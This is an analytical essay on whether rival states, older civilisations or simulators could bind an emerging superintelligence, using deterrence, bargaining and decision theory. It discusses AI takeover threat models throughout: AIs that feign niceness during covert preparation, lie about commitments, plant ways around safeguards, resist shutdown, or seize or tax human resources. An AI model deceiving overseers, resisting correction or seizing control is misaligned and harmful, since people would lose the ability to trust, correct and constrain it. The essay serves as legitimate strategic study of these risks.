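# Could an outside power enforce rules on an emerging superintelligence?

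## What does it mean to bind a superintelligence as it emerges?

A superintelligence is a system, or a civilisation run by such systems, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Most writing on the subject is about which goals its builders should give it and how they could tell whether they had succeeded. A separate question is whether an outside power could enforce a rule on a civilisation that is about to produce superintelligence, and whether the civilisation would still comply once it had grown much stronger. The rule might be to leave its neighbours' planets alone or to let inspectors into its computing centres.

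Here, "the newcomer" means the emerging superintelligence or the civilisation it belongs to, and an "outside authority" is any power that is not part of the newcomer and tries to make it follow rules. Four candidates appear in the literature. Rival states on the same planet could threaten a country whose laboratories are pulling ahead. An older civilisation elsewhere in space could send probes or weapons to a younger one. A founding civilisation could put an enforcer aboard every ship it sends to settle another star, as Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes. And a later civilisation could run detailed computer simulations of histories like the newcomer's and reward or punish the simulated newcomers, which would give any newcomer unsure whether it was simulated reason to be cautious. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom groups older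 civilisations, simulators and any gods there may be as the "cosmic host", and argues that such a host probably exists.

### Takeoff and the lead it might give

Takeoff is the period in which a system or civilisation rises from roughly human ability to superintelligence. It might be short because AI can work on improving itself. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes a possible intelligence explosion, in which early versions quickly build better ones.

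Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by how long they last: decades or centuries for a slow one, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, presents this alongside a definition based on economic growth from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The two measures can diverge because a laboratory might make most of its gains before releasing anything, in which case an outsider watching the economy would see very little.

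*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a recent model of agreements to restrain AI, defines takeoff as the period between an AI becoming able to automate machine-learning engineering and an AI surpassing human scientists in every field. If a laboratory puts half its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety, this period lasts 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Bostrom would class that as a moderate takeoff, though his end points are slightly different. Other forecasters expect diminishing returns, or shortages of hardware and data, to put a decade or more between the automation of research and superintelligence. An authority that needs five years to organise itself might act in time only if the slower forecasts are right.

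How much outside pressure an emerging superintelligence could ignore depends on its lead. A lead large enough to overpower all opposition is called a decisive strategic advantage. EA Forum's wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this always depends on the opposition at the time, so a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. This matters for enforcement because a power with no hope of defeating the superintelligence might still be able to hurt it badly, and so could still threaten it.

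*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first superintelligence would gain a lead nobody could close, because AI that improves AI would widen a small head start. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this by dividing AI progress into numbered levels. A very advanced system could plausibly overpower rivals who had only today's AI, but it is a much stronger claim that it could overpower rivals one level behind, as they would be in a close race. Robotics has also advanced comparatively slowly, so the leader might be unable to manufacture weapons fast enough to use its lead. The paper grants that self-improvement could open large gaps if its returns did not diminish. Its argument is good for a close race on one planet but weaker for civilisations around different stars, which could differ in age by millions of years.

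### Agreement, threat and force

A newcomer could come under a rule in three ways. The first is by agreeing to it voluntarily, because both sides do better with the deal than without it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some of these deals depend on neither side knowing how things will turn out. Two parties may both gain by promising to share while neither can tell who will come out ahead, but once one of them knows it has won, it has little reason to sign.

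It could also agree under threat. Unlike an offer, a threat would leave a refuser worse off than if the other party had never tried to influence it. A threat is credible when its target has reason to believe the other party would carry it out.

Or the authority could impose the rule by force, without asking for agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work on nuclear strategy supplies most of the vocabulary here, called this brute force and distinguished it from coercion. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, explains that brute force only has to overcome the target's strength, while coercion works on the target's interests and leaves it to choose whether to comply. A weak target can therefore defeat a strong coercer. The United States had far more force than North Vietnam but failed to coerce it.

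Forethought's nightwatchman is a form of brute force. It would be a superintelligence that keeps a decisive strategic advantage inside the colony and stops forbidden launches, though it could also enforce contracts the colonists chose freely. Bostrom and colleagues mention a similar possibility for Earth, where the world might prefer a path of development that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage to use if coordination were about to fail catastrophically.

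### Why compelling is harder than deterring

Schelling divided coercion into deterrence, which prevents an act by threatening a cost if the target does it, and compellence, a word he coined, which brings about an act by threatening a cost until the target does it. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, illustrates the difference with cars. A driver who parks across a road can sit still and leave the other driver to decide whether to collide. Making a parked car move is a good deal harder, because the approaching driver has to come so fast that only the parked driver can avert the crash.

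The compeller has to move first and often has to keep inflicting the punishment until the target gives way, so it must choose a punishment that it can bear for that long. The demand needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to. The demand also needs a limit. "Stop" is clear enough, but "go back" leaves open how far. The target must believe that yielding will end the pressure and not invite a second demand. This is harder for a compeller to prove than for a deterrer, who proves it every day by not shooting. Finally, yielding is humiliating because the target is seen to give in. A state that never attacked can say it never meant to, but the Soviet Union could hardly claim that it had been about to take its missiles out of Cuba anyway.

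Biddle reports that the political scientist Alexander Downes reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds about 35 percent of the time. Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for deterrence, because a state that did nothing may never have planned to act. The claim that deterrence is easier than compellence therefore rests more on Schelling's reasoning than on a comparison of success rates. The cases also all involve human governments.

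The kind of threat an outside authority would have to make depends on the rule. A rule against attacking one's neighbours calls for deterrence, while a demand to admit inspectors calls for compellence. A demand to slow down also largely calls for compellence, since Schelling observed that a threat meant to stop someone from continuing what they are already doing is much like a compellent threat. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to act during a takeoff, because the superintelligence is already growing by the time anyone sees it.

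The Cuban missile crisis suggests a way to soften the problem. The United States blockaded Cuba by putting ships in the path of Soviet freighters, then waited. Moscow had about two days to decide whether to risk a collision. This gave a compellent threat some of the advantages of a deterrent one.

### What enforcement requires

To hold a newcomer to a rule by threats or offers, an outside authority needs all of the following.

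1. It has to notice the takeoff. The most telling evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, belongs to the laboratories, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The newcomer may also hide. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, lists a stage of covert preparation in which an AI makes its plans and pretends to be nice.
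2. It has to reach the newcomer. If intelligent life is sparse, Bostrom notes, some regions may lie beyond the physical reach of every advanced power. Forethought reckons that neighbouring galaxies might need millions of years to learn of a conquest and prepare a response.
3. It has to be able to punish or reward. This takes knowledge as well as strength, because the authority must find out what the newcomer values or fears.
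4. It has to check compliance. Seen from another star, computers doing what their owner promised would probably look much like computers doing something else.
5. The newcomer has to believe it, both when it threatens and when it promises that compliance will end the matter.
6. The terms have to last. A newcomer that gives in while weak may soon be strong, and this creates a commitment problem: it is difficult to make a deal when one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. (Political scientists study this with a bargaining model of shifting power.) One possible remedy is self-binding, in which the newcomer changes its own goals or construction so that it can no longer break its promise.

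A power that rules by force does not need the emerging superintelligence to believe it, because it does not depend on what the superintelligence decides. But it needs far more strength than a power that relies on being believed, and that strength must be on site.

### When complying pays

A simple calculation shows how several of these requirements fit together. Let c be the cost to the newcomer of complying with the rule. Let q be its credence, meaning the probability it assigns, that an enforcer exists and will act. L is the loss if the enforcer punishes it and R the reward for complying. Complying costs c for certain and brings R with probability q, so it is worth qR − c. Refusing is worth −qL. The newcomer does better by complying when

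q(L + R) > c.

Suppose the newcomer values everything it could do with its galaxy at 100, and the rule requires it to leave a twentieth of the stars untouched, so c is 5. The enforcer threatens damage worth 60 and offers trade worth 10. The newcomer then complies if 70q > 5, which means its credence q must be above about 7 percent. At 10 percent, it complies because complying is worth −4 and refusing is worth −6. At 5 percent, it refuses because complying is worth −4.5 and refusing is worth −3. If the rule took half the stars instead, c would be 50, and the newcomer would comply only if its credence were above about 71 percent. An enforcer whose existence or resolve is in doubt can therefore impose only rules that require the newcomer to give up little.

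The uncertainty in q has different sources for different authorities. A rival state plainly exists, so the newcomer is unsure only whether it would act. With the cosmic host, the newcomer can't be sure that the enforcer exists or what it wants. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that Bostrom's idea relies on assumptions about the motives of aliens and superintelligences that need better grounding.

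The calculation also assumes perfect checking. Suppose instead that the enforcer catches a breach with probability d, wrongly punishes an obedient newcomer with probability f, and rewards any newcomer it takes to be obedient. The newcomer then complies only if q(d − f)(L + R) > c. With d at 0.8 and f at 0.1, the newcomer that complied at a credence of 10 percent no longer does, because 0.1 × 0.7 × 70 is 4.9, just below c. The formula expresses Schelling's point about assurances, since an enforcer that punishes the obedient as often as the disobedient gives nobody a reason to obey, however strong it is.

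A deeper omission is that the enforcer chooses whether to make a threat, while the formula treats the threat as a fixed feature of the newcomer's surroundings. Threats take resources to prepare and carry out, so an enforcer that could foresee a refusal might not make one. In that case, a newcomer that would have refused keeps its whole 100, while one that would have yielded loses 5. Or the enforcer might punish the refuser anyway, to impress others, and the refuser loses 60. So the newcomer's policy can affect whether anyone threatens it, and whether refusing threats is a good policy depends on how both sides reason.

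### Three decision theories

Philosophers distinguish several rules for choosing, and the following case separates the three that matter most here. A man goes on holiday just before moving out of town for good. His neighbour, an excellent judge of character, waters his plants only if she expects him to bring her a present. He is in the airport shop and doesn't know whether she has watered them. He cares only about his plants and his money.

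Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects from now on. He keeps his money under this rule because the plants are already alive or dead, and nothing he buys can change that.

Evidential decision theory is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. He buys the present because buying it would be good news, as it suggests that she foresaw a buyer and watered the plants. But if she had already sent him a photograph of healthy plants, he would learn nothing more about them by buying, and he would put the present back.

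An agent using updateless decision theory follows the policy that would have been best to adopt before it learned its situation. Before he left, the best policy was to buy the present whether or not he saw a photograph, because she waters plants for someone who would do that. So he buys it even after seeing the photograph.

An enforcer that can predict the newcomer is in the same position as the neighbour. Prediction could even replace contact. In an acausal agreement, parties that cannot communicate cooperate by each reasoning about what the other would do and acting on that reasoning. Bostrom suggests that a cosmic host could influence regions it does not control in this way. The host would model how the newcomer behaves and use that model to decide what happens in places the newcomer cares about. A newcomer that follows causal decision theory would see no reason to comply, because nothing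 it does now can change a model the host has already built.

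## Why act at takeoff, and what would keep the newcomer to its promise afterwards?

Even if an outside authority exists and the newcomer can hear and believe it, the authority still has to decide when to press its demand. Long before takeoff, nobody knows who will produce superintelligence, and there is little to bargain over. If the demand comes long after takeoff, the newcomer may be able to withstand anything the authority could do. In between, the authority can still do serious harm, and both sides can see that this won't last. Political scientists developed a theory of bargaining under these conditions to explain wars between states.

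### Why a declining power might attack

Fighting is destructive, so there is nearly always a way to divide what is at stake that both sides would prefer to war. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, gives two reasons why rational states fight anyway. One is that they hide how strong or determined they are. The other is the commitment problem, which arises even when neither side hides anything.

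In Fearon's model, a rising state makes a demand in each period, and its declining rival either concedes or goes to war. The rising state's chance of winning a war jumps after the first period and stays high. Both states know from the outset that the rising state will then demand the most its rival would concede rather than fight. The rising state can demand nothing in the first period, but if the coming shift in power is large compared with the losses from war, even that won't keep the peace, and the rival will attack before the shift.

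The declining side may attack because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, without expecting to be attacked itself. This can happen even when both sides understand each other's motives perfectly and neither wants conquest. So a newcomer that wishes nobody harm can still provoke an attack if everyone expects it to use its bargaining power once it has some.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) derives the most that a rising side can credibly offer, which is everything today plus whatever part of the future it could not later secure by fighting. Nobody would believe a bigger promise, because the rising side would later do better to fight than to keep it. War follows when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, the value that a peaceful settlement saves. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. If the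 authority's power declines over many periods, concessions may cover each step, but a takeoff of a few months is close to a single jump.

In a numerical example, everything the two sides could divide now is worth 1, and everything in the future is worth 9. The authority would win a war now with probability 0.9, but a war after takeoff with probability only 0.05. The winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses 1 by fighting.

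Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 to the authority and 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to the newcomer. If the authority waits, a later war would be worth −0.55 to it and 7.55 to the newcomer. Peace would avoid the combined loss of 2 from that war. If they split this gain evenly, the authority's share of the future is worth −0.55 + 1 = 0.45. If the newcomer also concedes the whole of the present, waiting is worth 1.45 to the authority. Even if the authority got the entire gain, waiting would be worth only 2.45, less than the 8 from fighting now, so it attacks.

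If the newcomer could bind itself to give the authority a fixed share of everything, present and future, any share between 0.8 and 1 would be at least as good for both as fighting.

| | Authority gets | Newcomer gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 8 | 0 |
| Newcomer concedes the present, with no binding promise | 1.45 | 8.55 |
| Binding share of 0.8 for the authority | 8 | 2 |
| Binding share of 0.9 for the authority | 9 | 1 |

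The newcomer would like the outcome in the second row best, but the authority won't allow it. If the newcomer can't bind itself, it gets a war it will probably lose, so being able to bind itself is worth up to 2 to it.

Without a binding promise, peace would hold only if the numbers were quite different. Even if the authority captures the whole saving from avoiding war, its later chance of winning would have to stay above about two-thirds. Alternatively, each side would have to lose nearly 3.8 in a war, more than a third of everything at stake. A war between nuclear powers might well be that destructive.

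The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon makes a weaker claim about 1914, that the expected growth of Russian power made German leaders more willing to risk war. They feared that growth, and Russia couldn't have credibly promised restraint in the Balkans, because once it was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy there. But the Germans also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

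In the models of Fearon and Powell, the rising side never starts a war, since it gains by waiting. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany and Japan were weak and rising before the Second World War and still went to war. A newcomer that expects an attack may not wait either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes such a security dilemma, in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand while the AI expects them to shut it down. In a simple game from *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), the AI can stay peaceful or seize control, and the human authorities can trust it or strike first. If the AI stands to gain from confrontation, the only equilibrium is for both to attack. The players cannot make a binding deal, however, so the game illustrates the problem but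 doesn't test any remedy.

Powell gives another reason to act early, one that doesn't depend on broken promises. Maintaining enough force to deter an opponent forever may take more resources than a single attempt to remove it. An authority that would have to guard against a superintelligence for thousands of years could reach that conclusion even if it trusted its own deterrent.

### Could the newcomer bind itself?

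A newcomer that needs a few undisturbed months would agree to almost anything, so the authority learns very little from its agreement alone. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what might be more credible. They ask how the United States, if it were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, could convince its rivals that it would not use that advantage to destroy them as states.

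They see two difficulties. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that penalties that look heavy today may be trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that a government's intentions can change, either because its personnel change or because the people in office want more as more comes within reach. A public promise constrains a leader because breaking it means losing face at home and abroad, but both problems weaken that constraint. The promise would reassure others only if the loss of face outweighed the gains that even a very aggressive government would expect from conquest. It is doubtful that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy if the country profited.

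Patell and Guest consider foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make the feared act very difficult or impossible afterwards. They think credible restraint would be hard to achieve, and might require technical breakthroughs and a great deal of policy work, if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. Restraint is easier to make credible when rivals are unsure that such power is possible, that America will get it, or that America would abuse it.

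The bargaining example shows roughly how much this uncertainty helps. Suppose the newcomer concedes the present and promises nine-tenths of the future, and the authority gets 0.45 if the newcomer breaks its promise. Waiting is then better than war only if the authority is at least 86 percent sure that the newcomer will keep its word. Even if the newcomer promises the entire future, the authority must be at least 77 percent sure, and below that no promise is large enough. But if the authority thinks there is only an even chance of takeoff, and that otherwise it will stay as strong as it is now, 71 percent confidence in the promise of nine-tenths is enough. If it puts the chance of takeoff below about 14 percent, it can wait without any promise about the future.

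Unlike a government, a superintelligence might be able to bind itself by rewriting its own goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that the ability to make commitments generally strengthens an agent that uses it carefully. But if an agent binds itself to cooperate inflexibly, others can adapt to it and exploit it, and several agents might race to make conflicting commitments.

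The harder part is showing an outsider that the binding is real. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a case where both sides badly want a deal. A laboratory has an AI that could grow into a superintelligence. A reckless competitor is two months from building another, which would wipe out both humanity and the first AI. The first AI offers to help in return for its freedom, and says it has made a binding commitment. The humans can't tell whether it has, is lying, or is sincerely mistaken about what it will want once it is far more intelligent. It could give them tools for inspecting its mind, but they would have no independent way to check the tools. An AI clever enough to design robust safeguards could also build in a way to get around them later.

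This argument is strong when the authority is less capable than the AI it has to inspect. It is weaker if the authority is an older civilisation with its own superintelligences, which might understand a young AI better than the AI understands itself. Even then, the authority would need close access to the AI. It would also have to watch the rest of the newcomer civilisation, because the AI's owners could still build a second one that has made no promise.

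The newcomer could give up some of its new strength instead of promising not to use it. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to do this, because it may avoid an attack. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, a practice known as compensation. The newcomer could similarly share its most advanced systems with the authority as it builds them, so that the balance of power between the two hardly changes.

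This requires the newcomer to trust the authority in turn. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, which led to the Winter War. Similarly, a newcomer that hands over an off switch, or half its computing power, will be easier to coerce the following year. Unless the authority can credibly promise not to exploit that advantage, the newcomer may prefer to fight.

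Two superintelligences might escape this by building a third that both trust and gradually transferring power to it until it could carry out the agreement itself. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions this possibility. The small steps fit Powell's analysis, because no single step shifts the balance of power by more than the surplus at stake. But both parties would have to understand the third system in detail, so the scheme is no easier for humans than inspecting the first AI was.

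### Agents that read each other's code

Computer programs, unlike states, can examine each other's decision procedures before they act. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each face two years in jail. Informing on the other takes a year off one's own sentence and adds two to the other's. Whatever the other does, informing saves a year, so on the usual analysis both inform and serve three years each, instead of the two they would have served if both had stayed silent.

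The players can also be programs that each receive the other's source code as input. A pair of programs is called a program equilibrium if neither programmer could do better by submitting a different one. In 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, described a program called FairBot that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and otherwise defects, which here means informing.

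Two FairBots cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, the theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this, so by the theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot then finds that proof and cooperates. The programs needn't be copies of each other or be written in the same programming language. The MIRI researchers also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but defects against some programs that would cooperate with anybody.

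FairBot does not need trust, reputation or a court. But MIRI uses proof as a stand-in for reasoning in general, and does not expect real AIs to rely on proofs. A modern AI is largely billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can yet use them to prove how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. An authority bargaining during takeoff would also have to predict how a later and far more capable version of the AI would act, whereas FairBot only examines the program that is about to move.

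The reading also has to affect what the authority does. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a grown superintelligence would have a practical reason to keep its promise only if the humans would have refused to release an AI that was going to break it. If they were desperate enough to release any AI, its honesty would have gained it nothing. It could also accept the deal, break its promise and keep everything if they couldn't tell an honest AI from a dishonest one.

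Whether the AI acts on that reason depends on its decision theory, as it did for the man whose neighbour watered his plants. The usual example is the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who is good at reading faces finds a man dying in the desert, and will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her when they arrive. She would take an updateless agent, who would pay, but leave behind a causal decision theorist, who would keep his money once he was safe.

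### A promise-keeping character

People sometimes keep promises even when nobody could punish them for breaking them. The online essay *Honorable AI* bases a plan on this. Humans would find or create an AI of roughly human ability that keeps its word even in extreme situations, then offer it a bargain. The AI would promise to stop every attempt to build artificial general intelligence for a thousand years, disturbing human life as little as possible. After that, it would divide the universe with humanity and leave for its own half. In return, humans would release it and let it grow. If it declined, it could continue its existing life for a while, but humans would eventually pause the simulated world it lived in.

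Suppose the AI never lies, can change itself into an agent that will do a particular thing, and knows whether the change has succeeded. When humans ask for the promise, it can say yes only if it will keep it. Because it prefers the bargain to nothing, it turns itself into an agent that will carry out the bargain, and can then truthfully say yes. On this account, honour works by making the AI bind itself. The AI doesn't have to share human values, which would be far harder to arrange, according to the essay.

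The essay concedes that most people who are honourable in ordinary life would probably not keep a promise to strange aliens for what might feel like a million years, with hardly anyone to hold them to it. An AI that honours any promise it finds convenient to make would also be easy to extort, so it needs a policy of refusing unfair deals. The AI should be close to human level when it promises, because a much less capable one might lose its commitment as it became more capable, and a much more capable one could fool the people questioning it. The essay considers a long ban on advanced AI, enforced by humans, a better plan.

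To find an AI that would keep its promise, humans might run many simulated societies of AIs, read what their members write about cases like Parfit's hitchhiker, check whether they kept their promises, and reject any whose reasoning was unclear. A member that suspected somebody outside was looking for honourable AIs would have a motive to pretend to be one.

The rarer honourable AIs are, the stricter the test has to be. If, for illustration, one candidate in a thousand is honourable, and the test passes all of those and 1 percent of the others, then only about 9 percent of the candidates that pass are honourable. To reach the minimum 77 percent confidence required in the bargaining example, the test could wrongly pass no more than about 3 in every 10,000 dishonourable candidates.

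A commenter on *Honorable AI* points out that the plan assumes humans can detect whether the AI is lying about this particular deal. The commenter grants that it is easy to avoid saying things one knows to be false, but doubts that it is easy to avoid ever letting oneself forget or muddle a fact in order to say something convenient later. On the other hand, the commenter suggests that a digital mind could be given much better means of changing itself than a person has.

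*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejects the premise that honour would survive. Humans probably evolved a dislike of cheating because they dealt with the same people again and again, and a general dislike was easier to evolve than the ability to calculate exactly how each act would affect their reputation. Training an AI need not produce the same dislike. People have also often broken promises to those with much less power, as when European settlers broke treaties with Native American peoples who could no longer resist. Few adults feel bound by what they promised at the age of four, and a mature superintelligence may regard a promise from its early days the same way.

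The four-year-old is a poor comparison for an AI that set out to preserve its commitment, since children don't plan their own development. *Honorable AI* argues that carefully improving yourself is much easier than making a new mind from scratch that will be nice to you. That seems plausible for small changes, but the bargain only works if the commitment outlasts very large ones. A mind can also drop a promise for good reasons. For example, it may grow wiser and decide that the other party is cruel and that keeping its word would be wrong.

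### Could trade keep the peace?

If the outside power can't rely on reading the newcomer's mind or on its character, the newcomer might still keep its promise because it gains more from continued dealings than from breaking it. In the research on this idea, humanity is the weaker party that wants protection and an AI is the newcomer.

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein, starts from present law, under which AIs are property. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals would rather switch it off and replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The AI therefore has strong reason to resist, which gives humans more reason to shut it down. The paper models this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disabling the other, although both would prefer peace.

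Threatening the AI with further penalties does little, because it already expects to be switched off whatever it does. Granting it a right not to be switched off doesn't solve the problem either, because humans can't credibly promise to respect that right as AIs grow more capable, and any gain it gives one side is a loss to the other. A contract not to attack would also be worthless, because nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit after a breach.

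Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans might supply computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Courts can enforce small bargains like that, and each one leaves both sides a little better off. Over enough time, the expected gains from trade outweigh what either side could win by destroying the other, so peace becomes an equilibrium.

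The model assumes that each side has something the other wants and that they will keep trading. Salib and Goldstein expect this to hold for longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than humans at everything may do best by leaving the less valuable work to them and spending its time on what matters more to it. In later work, Salib and Goldstein exclude the most advanced systems from the argument because such an AI might want nothing humans have and face no risk in attacking them.

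In the bargaining example, the newcomer keeps 1.8 of the future under a binding share of 0.8, but it can expect 7.55 if it breaks the deal and fights after takeoff. If only the threat of losing trade holds it to the deal, that trade must be worth at least 5.75, nearly two-thirds as much as everything else the future holds. A less demanding rule would need less trade to support it.

Repeated dealing also fails to deter betrayal when a single betrayal can destroy the other side. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to be neighbours for a long time doesn't protect either of them, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

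Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks how an AI would behave if it cared nothing for humans and they couldn't punish it. His AI wants zinc, which humans own and produce. If rival AIs are nearby, humans can move part of their production to one that takes less, so the local AI restrains itself. If there are no rivals and humans can't escape, the AI can still choose between seizing everything and taking a regular tax that leaves people a reason to keep working.

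Let S be what it gets by seizing everything once, s what it gets in each later period from a ruined humanity, and T the tax it could collect every period. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next period's income compared with this period's. It prefers to tax if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S at 10, T at 6 and s at 1, the AI taxes as long as δ is at least 0.44. Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough because it can make backups of itself and so has no natural lifespan. He calls such an AI a rational autocrat, after the economist Mancur Olson's theory that a secure ruler takes less from his subjects than a roving bandit does, because he has a stake in what they produce later. The AI might bind itself to a fixed tax so that humans would invest more. Thompson admits that the same logic permits slavery, with the owner providing food and medical care where they pay for themselves.

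Thompson then removes the long-term stake and gives the AI a single chance to take what it can. Humans can respond by producing only enough zinc to live on, which leaves no surplus to steal. If the AI is patient enough, it pays them in advance to produce more. Thompson takes this idea from research on producers in precolonial west central Africa, who traded on credit with the bandits who might have robbed them.

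The case for taxing assumes that s is smaller than T, so that the AI would be poorer after ruining humanity than it would be taxing it. If it could instead clear people off the land, run the mines with machines, and collect 7 each period from then on, the left side of the inequality would be at most 3 while the right side would still be 4. The AI would then seize everything, however patient it was. Trading on credit has a similar weakness. It requires that the AI gain more by buying from humans than by ignoring them, and more by ignoring them than by robbing people who produce only enough to live on. An AI that wanted the land itself might rob them anyway. Comparative advantage shows that trading with humans is better for the AI than leaving them idle, but an AI that could put their land and energy to better use might gain more by taking them. Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from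 humans and harms them only as a side effect. He suggests that they might pay it to stop, but doesn't say what they could offer that it would want.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this question. Humans get a share of the resources and the AI gets the rest. Without human labour, institutions and infrastructure, the AI produces only a fraction θ of what it otherwise could, so θ measures how independent it is. An AI that doesn't care about humans will give them a share only if it can produce more with human support and the remaining resources than with all the resources and no human support. The largest share it would give is therefore 1 − θ.

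If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before AI existed. When θ is 0.6, the AI would give humans up to 0.4 of the resources, so a deal could benefit both, provided the human share is also large enough to keep the institutions the AI depends on running. When θ is 0.95, the AI would give at most 0.05. Both sides could still prefer a peaceful agreement to a breakdown, but humans would be worse off than if they had never built the AI.

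Once the AI is fully independent of humans, they can no longer bargain by withholding trade, only by threatening damage. To get back their tenth of the resources, they would have to be able to inflict a loss of more than a tenth of everything the AI could produce. As the AI becomes more productive, any fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller part of its output, so the threat weakens just when humans have nothing else to bargain with. Mohseni assumes that a more capable AI is both more independent and less vulnerable, but new kinds of work for humans could keep it dependent for longer.

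Almost any open-ended goal is easier to achieve with more land and energy, so an AI that didn't need humans could still have reason to harm them. Some writers argue that it would have less reason to, which might be true if it was content with what it had. Mohseni finds that an AI whose appetite has no limit must care more about human welfare as its capability grows, to a degree that approaches perfect alignment. Even an AI that cared enough at the start might not stay that way. If there are many variants and those that keep more for themselves spread faster, the caring ones last only as long as somebody reliably penalises the rest.

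## Which kinds of agent would give in to a threat?

An outside power that doubts an emerging superintelligence's promises can still threaten it for as long as the power can hurt it. Whether the superintelligence gives in depends on how it makes decisions and what it wants.

Suppose the authority tells the newcomer to close some of its computing centres. If the newcomer complies, it loses 3 and the authority gains 3. If it refuses, the authority can punish it, in which case the newcomer loses 10 and the authority loses 1. If the authority makes no demand, or makes one and then backs down, neither side gains or loses anything.

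### One demand, several decision theories

If the authority has committed itself to punishing a refusal, for example by handing its weapons to a machine that nobody can recall, a newcomer that follows causal decision theory complies, because it would lose 3 by complying and 10 by refusing. Without that commitment, an authority that also follows causal decision theory would not punish a newcomer that had already refused, because it would lose 1 and gain nothing by doing so. The newcomer will therefore refuse if it knows this.

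The authority takes a risk by committing to a threat. If the newcomer gives in with probability p, the threat's expected value to the authority is 3p − (1 − p), which is positive only if p is above a quarter. An authority that is sure the newcomer will refuse makes no threat, because it would lose 1 by doing so. A newcomer that would have refused therefore loses nothing, while one that would have complied is threatened and loses 3.

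Parfit, who devised the hitchhiker case, also imagined a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a few minutes. Threats and torture no longer influence him, so the robber cannot get the safe open and can only flee.

The drug protects the man only if the robber notices its effect and calculates whether the threat is still worthwhile. Some authorities would punish a refusal regardless of what they had predicted, perhaps because they built the machine long before this newcomer existed, or because they want to frighten others. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on threats between powerful agents, argues that carrying out a threat makes later ones more believable, though it probably harms the threatener's standing more often than it helps. A newcomer that refuses such an authority loses 10.

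The newcomer's better policy therefore depends on how common each kind of authority is. Suppose a share r of authorities threaten everyone and punish every refusal, while the rest threaten only those they correctly expect to give in. A newcomer whose policy is to comply is always threatened and loses 3. One whose policy is to refuse loses 10r on average, so refusing is better if r is below 0.3.

A causal decision theorist with enough warning can adopt that policy too, because it can bind itself beforehand to any policy it expects to benefit from (DiGiovanni 2023, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*). On this view, the theories differ only when the agent had no chance to commit itself in time. A newcomer during takeoff could easily be in that position, because the authority may have made its prediction by studying the newcomer's ancestors.

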